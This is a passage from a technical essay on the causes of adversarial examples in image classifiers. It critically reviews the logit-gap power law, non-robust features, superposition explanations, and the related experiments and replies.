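Part of their evidence was that adversarial training with one-step attacks protected ImageNet networks against perturbations between 0.2 and 32 but made little difference below 0.2. At 0.2, a standard NASNet-A, the most accurate network in the study, had a lower adversarial error than the adversarially trained Inception networks. They also cited Papernot and colleagues, who found that defences that work only against small white-box perturbations fail against black-box ones of the same size, while defences that work against larger perturbations also resist black-box attacks. Failure against the black-box perturbations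 is a sign of gradient masking.

The evidence about large perturbations is weaker than it looks, because the ImageNet measurements used one-step attacks. A single step follows the slope at the original image, which becomes a poor guide as the step gets longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed that PGD can fool an ordinary network on almost every image at perturbation sizes where FGSM still fails on many. With an attack that strong, the error stops growing simply because almost no correctly labelled images remain.

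The protection from adversarial training may also be weaker than it appears. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network resisted one-step attacks far better than many-step ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed more generally that attackers can get around defences that rely on gradient masking.

For ordinary networks, this problem affects measurements at small $\varepsilon$ less, because the slope changes little over a short distance. On MNIST, one step of FGSM and 20 steps of PGD gave similar exponents, 1.2 and 1.3.

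### From a perturbation to the logits

To explain the power law, Cubuk and colleagues analysed the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance $\varepsilon$ straight along the gradient of the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

We number the classes by their logits on the original image, so that $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_N$, and assume the network classifies the image correctly, so class 1 is the true class. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes $\partial z_j/\partial x_i$, with one row per pixel value and one column per class. Let $r_j = \partial L/\partial z_j$ be the rate at which the loss changes with logit $j$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_x L = Jr$.

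Over a short distance, each logit changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$:

$$z(x') \approx z(x) + \varepsilon\,\Gamma(x), \qquad \Gamma(x) = \frac{J^{\top} J r}{\lVert J r \rVert_2}$$

The number $\Gamma_j$ is the rate at which logit $j$ rises as the image moves along the attack's direction. The gap between the top class and class $j$ therefore closes at a rate of $\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1$, and class $j$ catches up at

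$$\hat\varepsilon_j = \frac{\Delta_{1j}}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}$$

where $\Delta_{1j} = z_1 - z_j$. The label changes at the smallest positive value of $\hat\varepsilon_j$ among all the rivals. If the runner-up is 0.5 behind and gains 2 per unit of distance, it catches up at a distance of 0.25.

This resembles the estimate of the input margin, but $\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1$ is the closing rate along FGSM's direction, whereas the gradient gap is the fastest possible rate. FGSM therefore needs a perturbation at least as long as the best attack's.

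With the cross-entropy loss, $r_j$ equals the probability $p_j$ for a wrong class and $p_1 - 1$ for the correct one. The gradient then becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq 1} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_1)$$

Each term is weighted by one rival class's probability and points in the direction in which that class gains on the top class fastest. If the top two classes nearly tie and every other class is far behind, the runner-up's term dominates. FGSM then moves the image in almost the best direction for swapping the top two, even though only the correct class appears in its formula.

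### The same closing rate for every image

The rates $\Gamma_j$ differ from image to image and have no simple formula. Cubuk and colleagues therefore replaced them with their averages over the dataset, $\langle\Gamma_j\rangle$. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation, because they use it to replace the many separate forces on a particle with an average one. They also ignored every rival except the runner-up, which leaves

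$$\hat\varepsilon \approx \frac{\Delta_{12}}{\langle\Gamma_2\rangle - \langle\Gamma_1\rangle}$$

Images now differ only in their logit gaps. If the average closing rate is 2, a perturbation of length 0.05 reverses every gap below 0.1. We can predict the error at a given $\varepsilon$ by counting the images whose gap is below $\varepsilon$ times the closing rate.

The count treats every image as correctly classified before the attack. Cubuk and colleagues considered this harmless because networks with very different clean accuracy had similar exponents. On MNIST, the predicted distances still correlated strongly with the actual ones.

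The averaging can mislead for single images. An image with a moderate gap and steep gradients may be easier to attack than one with a tiny gap and shallow gradients. It matters less for the exponent. If each image has its own closing rate, the share of images fooled by a very small perturbation is

$$\varepsilon \times (\text{density of gaps at zero}) \times (\text{average closing rate among near-ties})$$

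This is still proportional to $\varepsilon$, as long as the density and the average rate are finite and above zero.

### How often the top two logits nearly tie

The last step is to find the distribution of the gaps. Cubuk and colleagues assumed that an image's $N$ logits are drawn independently from one distribution, which can have almost any shape.

The $j$-th highest logit lies within a small distance $t$ of the highest only if all $j-1$ logits from the second to the $j$-th do. The chance of each doing so is roughly proportional to $t$, so the chance of all doing so is proportional to $t^{\,j-1}$. The density of the gap is the rate at which this chance grows with $t$, so it is proportional to $t^{\,j-2}$.

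The full calculation gives the same answer. Let $f$ be the density of a single logit and $F(r)$ the probability that it lies below $r$. The density of the gap $\Delta$ between the highest and the $j$-th highest is

$$P(\Delta_{1j}=\Delta) = N(N-1)\binom{N-2}{j-2}\int F(r)^{N-j}\,\big[F(r+\Delta)-F(r)\big]^{j-2} f(r)\,f(r+\Delta)\,dr$$

The factors inside the integral correspond to one logit at $r$, one at $r+\Delta$, $j-2$ between them and the remaining $N-j$ below $r$. The factor in front is the number of ways to assign logits to these positions. When $\Delta$ is small, the square bracket is approximately $f(r)\Delta$, so the density is approximately $C\Delta^{j-2}$, where $C$ depends on the distribution.

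For the runner-up class, $j = 2$ and the exponent is zero, so the density is flat near zero. A gap between 0 and 0.01 is about as common as one between 0.01 and 0.02. The share of images with a gap below $t$ therefore grows in proportion to $t$, and the adversarial error grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. This predicts $B = 1$, close to the exponents measured for FGSM and PGD.

Ten independent logits that are uniform between 0 and 1 make a concrete example. The chance that the top two lie within $t$ of each other is exactly

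$$P(\Delta_{12} < t) = 1-(1-t)^{10} \approx 10t$$

while the chance that the third highest also lies within $t$ of the top is about $45t^2$.

| $t$ | Second highest within $t$ of the top | Third highest within $t$ of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| 0.02 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 65.1% | 26.4% |

Doubling $t$ from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the share of close runner-ups and nearly quadruples the share of close third classes. At $t = 0.1$, the true share of close runner-ups is 65.1%, below the 100% given by the straight-line estimate $10t$. The share grows more slowly as $t$ increases because more cases are already within range.

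Cubuk and colleagues compared this theory with the logits of real networks. In all their models, the density of $\Delta_{12}$ was nearly flat close to zero, and the densities for lower-ranked classes rose more and more steeply, as predicted. For NASNet-A on ImageNet, the distributions at small gaps looked much like those of five million random sets of ten uniform logits. But the exponents for lower-ranked classes were often not whole numbers. The researchers suspected this was because real logits are correlated. For instance, a photograph that gets a high score for one breed of dog tends to get high scores for similar breeds.

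For the runner-up, independence between logits matters less than it seems to, because the density of gaps at zero only has to be finite and positive. That also holds for correlated logits unless something keeps the top two apart. Because the condition is so general, the exponent is of limited help in choosing between explanations. Cubuk and colleagues concluded from the match with random logits that training raises the largest logit enough to make a network accurate, but does not correlate the logits strongly enough to make near-ties rarer than this simple scaling implies.

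### Which class overtakes first

The mean-field estimate considers only the top two classes. Cubuk and colleagues justified this by noting that the second-ranked class was the first to overtake the top class in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks below size 50. Later experiments with more classes found lower percentages, although they measured the final label rather than the first class to overtake.

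Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, attacked three networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They recorded how often the wrong label was the class the network had ranked second for the original image.

| Network | FGSM: new label was the runner-up | FGSM: new label ranked 2nd to 5th | DeepFool: new label was the runner-up | DeepFool: new label ranked 2nd to 5th |
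|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 29.9% | 58.2% | 73.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 73.9% | 65.8% | 92.1% |

A label picked at random from the other 364 classes would be the runner-up only 0.3% of the time, so both attacks change the label to the runner-up far more often than chance. DeepFool is more comparable to the 95% figure because it moves toward the nearest estimated boundary and stops soon after the label changes. Even so, the new label was not the runner-up in about a quarter to a third of cases. With hundreds of related classes, a lower-ranked class with a steep gradient is more likely to overtake the top class before the runner-up does.

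FGSM takes one step of a fixed length, which can carry the image past the runner-up's region into another class. Li and colleagues also ran a version of FGSM on AlexNet that had to give the wrong class a probability of at least 90%. Their method for recovering the original label from the new one then succeeded in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% for ordinary FGSM. They suggested that an attack has to go beyond the usual few competing classes to reach such a high probability.

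The wrong label is also often a high-ranked alternative when attacks transfer between networks. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They produced 289,244 cases in which an adversarial image made for one network fooled another. In about 60% of these cases, the wrong label had ranked second or third in the fooled network's output for the original photograph, and in 71% it had ranked in the top five. When the photograph showed a dog or a related animal, the wrong label was another member of the same group 84.6% of the time.

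Ozbulak and colleagues used two attacks, one of which was PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 38 on the 0–255 scale, far larger than the sizes at which the power law holds. The wrong answer is therefore still usually a high-ranked class when perturbations are large, although the second-ranked class alone no longer accounts for most wrong answers.

### The exponent that the theory does not predict

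The derivation covers attacks that effectively push towards the runner-up class. Cubuk and colleagues called the exponent for the least-likely-class step anomalous and gave no formula for it.

The least likely of ten classes has the tenth-highest logit, and the chance that its gap to the highest logit is below $t$ grows as $t^9$. For ten uniform logits and $t = 0.01$, this chance is about $10^{-17}$. If their result applied directly, the adversarial error would grow as $\varepsilon^9$ on MNIST and as $\varepsilon^{999}$ on ImageNet, but the measured exponents were between 1.8 and 2.5.

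One reason for the mismatch is that the attack can cause an error without reaching its target. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* notes that the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one. A small step towards this target may reverse the order of two closely matched top classes long before the target itself ranks near the top.

That alone would suggest an exponent of 1 again, because the images that change label would still be those with near-ties. A cancellation may account for the exponent of about 2. FGSM always pushes against the correct label, while the least-likely-class step uses only the network's own output. Suppose that a network's logits for "dog" and "wolf" nearly tie on many images, half of them showing dogs and half showing wolves. A step that happens to favour "wolf" turns some correctly labelled dogs into errors, but it also corrects about as many wolves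 that the network had labelled as dogs. Adversarial error is a difference between two accuracies, so these changes cancel. The remainder grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2$. This explanation fits the measured range, but it assumes that the true labels are evenly split at near-ties, which Cubuk and colleagues did not measure.

### How training changes the gaps

Cubuk and colleagues stated that the statistics of the logit gaps do not change significantly during training. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues saw large changes when they tracked the gaps of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Under standard training, the gaps soon became large and spread almost symmetrically around their average. Under adversarial training, they stayed small for most of the run. The adversarially trained networks had much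 smaller gaps on average than the standard ones, and the distribution of their gaps peaked at zero, with few above 5.

The two findings are compatible if only the shape of the distribution very close to zero is universal. A flat density there gives an exponent of 1 whether near-ties are common or rare. But the number of near-ties changes, and the constant $A$ changes with it.

The comparison also shows that counting near-ties is not enough to rank networks by robustness. Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had more near-ties than the standard networks, yet they labelled 41.5% of images correctly under attack, compared with none for the standard networks. The gaps in the adversarially trained networks must therefore close much more slowly. Within these networks, images with larger gaps were much more likely to survive the attack, as the formula for $\hat\varepsilon_j$ suggests.

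A similar trade-off may explain why adversarial training helped Cubuk and colleagues' ImageNet networks so little against perturbations smaller than 0.2. If the training makes the gap between the top two classes close more slowly but also creates more near-ties, the two effects would largely offset each other for tiny perturbations. The benefit would appear only with larger perturbations, which can also close the bigger gaps in a standard network. Seguin and colleagues used smaller images and a stronger kind of adversarial training, so their results do not confirm this for ImageNet.

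The derivation treats near-ties as a statistical fact and doesn't explain why they remain after training. Akhtar and Mian discuss a possible mechanism, evolutionary stalling, proposed by Rozsa and colleagues. Under this proposal, training images stop contributing to the loss once the network classifies them correctly, so they may stay close to the boundary.

With the cross-entropy loss, however, the contribution fades gradually as the gap grows. In a two-class problem, the gradient with respect to the logits of a correctly classified image is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, $1/(1+e^{\Delta_{12}})$. This is 0.5 at a tie and 0.0067 at a gap of 5. Stalling can therefore explain why gaps stop growing once they are a few units wide, but an image whose top two logits nearly tie still produces a large gradient.

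### The case against depth, dimension and overfitting

Cubuk and colleagues argued largely by elimination. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, yet its adversarial error follows the same law as that of very deep networks, so they concluded that depth does not explain why adversarial examples are common. They also rejected high dimension as the cause, because the law holds for datasets whose images differ greatly in size. They think adversarial examples are common because many inputs have a small $\Delta_{12}$.

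Their abstract lists overfitting among the earlier explanations, and the shuffled-label network is the most direct evidence about it. That network is an extreme case of overfitting, because it memorised labels unrelated to the images. Its exponent was 1.2, at the top of the range for ordinary MNIST networks. Overfitting therefore does not produce a different law, but it could still raise the error at every perturbation size.

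The same reservation applies to dimension. The exponent $B$ describes how fast the error grows, while the constant $A$ also depends on how fast the gaps close. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks become steeper as images get larger, which would increase $A$ without changing $B$. Cubuk and colleagues accepted that the level of error can vary, and tried to lower it by penalising prediction entropy and searching automatically for better network designs.

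They list linearity among the earlier explanations, but their own derivation assumes that the logits respond linearly to small perturbations. They therefore keep Goodfellow and colleagues' reasoning about how fast a perturbation changes the scores, and add that the scores often need to change very little to switch the predicted class.

### From "origin" to "universal form"

Cubuk and colleagues make a stronger claim about the cause in some versions of their work than in others. In the November 2017 abstract, they name networks' "inherent uncertainty" about their own predictions as the main origin of adversarial examples. In the closing section they are more restrained, claiming a universal pattern in logit gaps and adversarial error, and an important role for network design.

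A shorter version appeared in the workshop track of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. In the workshop abstract, Cubuk and colleagues replace the sentence about the origin with the statement that "distributions of logit differences have a universal functional form". Both abstracts include the list of earlier explanations and the claim that this leads to the power law. The entry on Google's research site gives the conference and the year 2018 but keeps the stronger wording.

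The workshop wording fits the evidence better. The experiments show a common pattern in the gaps between the top two classes and in how the error grows, and the derivation connects the two. Calling near-ties the origin would also require showing that they, rather than steep gradients, are the reason such small perturbations cause errors.

Surveys have mostly repeated the stronger claim. Akhtar and Mian quote it under a heading that names prediction uncertainty as a cause. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) repeats it in a passage about non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help a classifier but are easy to change with small perturbations. Cubuk and colleagues' derivation doesn't involve such features, only the sizes of the logits and the rates at which they change.

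## Fragile features and superposition: two later explanations

Cubuk and colleagues' derivation takes as given the rates at which the logits change. Two later explanations address why those rates are so high. One is that images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and an attacker can overwrite them. The other is that networks store more patterns than they can keep separate, so changing one disturbs the others.

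### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

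It is robust if the correlation remains positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can change it enough that it no longer does. In the toy images of Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, the direction of the line and a slight difference in brightness both predict the label, but only the direction is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either feature.

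### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to push the network's prediction towards it. On the 0–1 scale, the $\ell_2$ limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection from ImageNet.
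3. They gave each altered image the target class as its label.
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

A perturbation of length 0.5 changes a typical pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 2.3 levels out of 255, so a dog image perturbed and relabelled "frog" still looks like a dog.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
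|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because every dog in that version was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call clean dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs.

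This is hard to reconcile with the view that the network is merely unsure. If a perturbation only tipped an undecided network, it would carry no information about the target class, and the new network would learn nothing useful from it. The target also rarely had the second-highest score, so most of these attacks had to close a larger gap than a near-tie. The formula for when one logit overtakes another still holds, since it doesn't specify which directions are steep or why.

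The result also suggests why attacks transfer. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of image will tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that overwrites those patterns fools both. Schmidt and colleagues' proof did not cover that case. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs with higher accuracy on clean images, though this is a correlation across only five designs.

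In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these new images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy against perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 0.5. The figures were 95.3% and 0.0% for ordinary training on the original images, and 90.8% and 70.9% for adversarial training. Changing only the training images gave some robustness, but less than a third of what adversarial training gave.

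### Replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random targets. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, so a perturbation that slightly strengthens a visible cue for the target class is enough to make the labels correlate with that cue. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on that version, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the version with fixed targets. The 43.7% accuracy from fixed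 targets is therefore much stronger evidence than the 63.3% from random targets.

In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh pointed out that a feature can count as non-robust simply because it mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues replied that such mixtures could not have produced their result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label. The new network would then fail on clean images.

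Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set with unaltered images, provided that the wrong labels are another network's errors. Ilyas and colleagues thought the same process explained both experiments. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may call a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which also helps it classify real frogs.

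Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, using an attack that pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the true label. At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, the attack fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the attacks transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images, relabelled with the next class, reached 2.5% accuracy on clean images, against 23.7% when the images came from PGD. Some adversarial examples therefore contain almost nothing that other networks can learn from.

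Nakkiran also built a problem without any fragile features. Each image was either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were flipped. Pixels ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 noisy examples, a change of 0.01 altered its label on almost every test image. Sanyal and colleagues later analysed this damage from memorised labels.

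Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so fixing every fault in the network would not remove those examples.

### How much of the vulnerability comes from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted an adversarial example as a bug if the perturbation barely changed the four networks' average output. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small $\ell_\infty$ sizes were bugs, while larger attacks mostly changed features that the networks shared.

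This is relevant to the power law, which Cubuk and colleagues measured for small perturbations, where shared features seem to matter least. But the test may overcount bugs, because a small change to a shared feature can fool one network and be too weak to affect the others. Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations behaved this way, transferring far more often when scaled up.

A second test by Crawford and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images with perturbations of size 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label 95% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method went back to their true label 86% of the time. One would expect this if the Nakkiran images depended on quirks of one network's weights.

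Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built training sets from the features of an ordinary classifier and trained networks on them by other methods, such as restoring hidden parts of an image or matching two altered copies of it. They then added a linear classifier and expressed its accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share among four training methods was 31% for non-robust features and 79% for robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits the explanation but does not refute it, because the shortcuts still predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

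Crawford and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, to test networks trained on images with the fragile features removed. Robust accuracy was at best around 12% for perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 4/255. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The robustness that Ilyas and colleagues obtained from data alone therefore mostly disappears under these attacks. Their relabelling result, however, has held up. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the experiment on five kinds of medical image and finds useful non-robust features there too.

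### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

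The cost is interference. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The strength that the network reads for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Five features can share two dimensions if their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the points of a star. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, so setting both neighbours of an absent feature to 0.5 gives that feature a reading of 0.31. On ordinary inputs, few features are active together, and the network can cancel this interference by subtracting a small threshold. But an attacker can activate many interfering features at once. Their small effects add up, as small pixel changes do in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

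Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence. First, they argue that superposition would explain six known facts, including transfer, the noise-like look of perturbations and the relabelling result. In their view, a network can learn from the relabelled images because the attack activates combinations of useful features.

The other three lines are experiments. In the first, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, measured as the number of features stored per hidden unit. Networks with more superposition were also more vulnerable to $\ell_2$ perturbations 10% as long as the input, except for a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. The experiment is an imperfect intervention because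 making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change alone should make the networks more robust, so it would hide the trend rather than create it.

They then reversed the experiment by training the same networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given feature frequency, this adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Some networks became more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

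The last experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially at $\ell_2$ sizes of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial training therefore changes a stand-in for superposition, but this doesn't show that superposition makes ResNet-18 vulnerable. Showing that would require changing superposition directly, which they had no way to do.

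They also report a correlation between PGD attacks and the number of active features. In the network's last stage, the autoencoder found an average of 126 active features for clean images and 351 for PGD images. The average for FGSM images was 128, almost the same as for clean ones, so an attack does not always leave this sign of interference.

### Tests of superposition

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition more directly. Their inputs contained separate evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass this evidence through $m$ hidden units. With $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. With $m = k$, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. However, a network with that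 many units can also compute the true rule exactly, so the experiment does not distinguish between interference and ordinary inaccuracy as the cause of adversarial examples.

They also predicted the direction of the attack. If $W$ is the matrix that maps inputs to hidden units and $w_j$ holds the weights that produce logit $j$, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for changing the prediction from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because this expression is the gradient of the logit difference in any linear network, with or without superposition.

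Their transfer results are stronger evidence. When the input features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, when this layer had two units for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the logits of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularisation, raised it to 0.79 in a network without a narrow layer. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

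Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the two explanations. Elimadi trained Gorton and Lewis's small network on 30 strong and 70 weak input features. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. But the task was reconstruction, so "non-robust" meant only "weak". Elimadi had also chosen sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to discard more features.

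### Effects on the gradient and the logit gap

Both explanations mainly concern the gradient gap, though the first also involves the logit gap. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the inputs vary independently in each direction, the logit difference has a slope of $2\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ along a direction with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and that direction adds $2\mu_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ to the logit gap at the centre of a class.

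Suppose one direction has $\mu_i = \sigma_i = 1$ and another has $\mu_i = \sigma_i = 0.01$. Each adds 2 to the gap, so they are equally useful. But their slopes are 2 and 200, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.02 is enough to close the total gap of 4.

For a slightly simplified version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training replaces each variance with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma_i^4}{4}}$$

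where $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $\lambda = 100$, the slope in the faint direction falls from 200 to 1.8, while the other slope barely changes. The gap halves to about 2, yet closing it now takes a perturbation of 0.74. Seguin and colleagues saw the same combination in adversarially trained networks, which had smaller logit gaps and were more robust.

Superposition makes the gap between two classes' logits depend on inputs unrelated to either class. In a linear network without interference, only the evidence for those two classes affects the gap. Suppose that the evidence for each class is a single input with a slope of size 1, and that interference gives 98 other inputs slopes of size 0.1. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gap's gradient rises from 2 to 11.8, so an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation about a sixth as large closes the same gap. Interference usually shifts the gap on a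 clean image only a little, because few features are active at once. Neither fragile features nor superposition predicts how many images have a gap close to zero, the quantity that underlies Cubuk and colleagues' power law.

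## Is a small logit gap a cause or a restatement?

An attack changes a network's label when another class's logit overtakes the top one. Every error passes through a tie in this way, whatever makes the network vulnerable, so the tie does not explain why the network is vulnerable. Cubuk and colleagues go further, inferring from the shared power law that small gaps, not depth or dimension, make adversarial examples common.

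That conclusion also requires that the size of a gap measures how easily an attack can close it, and that the rival explanations predict a different growth of error.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

Multiplying every logit of a trained classifier by 10 keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier gives every input the same label as before. Its decision boundaries do not move, and every image keeps the same input margin. Cubuk and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from the definitions.

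The network's apparent certainty changes enormously. If only two classes matter, a gap of 1 means 73% confidence. The same image now has a gap of 10, which means 99.995%. Most of the near-ties have disappeared, yet the network is no harder to fool, because its gradients have grown tenfold as well:

$$\frac{10\,(z_1 - z_2)}{\lVert 10\,\nabla z_1 - 10\,\nabla z_2 \rVert_q} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\lVert \nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2 \rVert_q}$$

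The gap alone therefore can't measure vulnerability.

Some real classifiers have an explicit setting for this scale. CLIP computes each logit by dividing the similarity between an image and a caption by a number called the temperature. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, prove that changing the temperature makes the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing the predicted class. Suppose the best caption beats the second best by 0.02 in similarity. At a temperature of 0.01, the logit gap is 2 and the top class is 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up. At 0.07, the logit gap is 0.29 and the top class is only 1.3 times as probable.

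Cubuk and colleagues have a reply available. Their formula does not use the raw gap. It compares the gap with a rescaled perturbation size,

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\big(\langle\Gamma_2\rangle - \langle\Gamma_1\rangle\big),$$

which is the original size times the network's average closing rate. They also claim universality only for the shape of the gap distribution near zero, and allow its height to differ between networks.

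With this reply, the power law still holds when the logits are rescaled. Suppose ten independent logits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the density of gaps at zero is 10. If gaps close at a rate of 2 per unit of distance, a perturbation of length 0.001 fools the classifier on 10 × 2 × 0.001, or 2%, of the images. Stretching the logits to the range from 0 to 10 lowers the density to 1 and raises the closing rate to 20, so the fraction is still 2%.

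The formula does not show that small logit gaps cause the vulnerability. It counts a gap as small only relative to $\tilde\varepsilon$, which contains the gradients. An image therefore has a small gap if a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can close it, which means roughly that its input margin is below $\varepsilon$. Saying that many images have small gaps then amounts to saying that many images have small input margins, which is the fact that needs explaining.

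### An exponent that every explanation predicts

The case against high dimension rests on exponents close to 1 for images of very different sizes. But a more general derivation gives the same exponent without mentioning logits at all. Let $p(m)$ be the density of input margins among the images that the network labels correctly. The strongest possible attack of size $\varepsilon$ fools every image whose margin is at most $\varepsilon$, so

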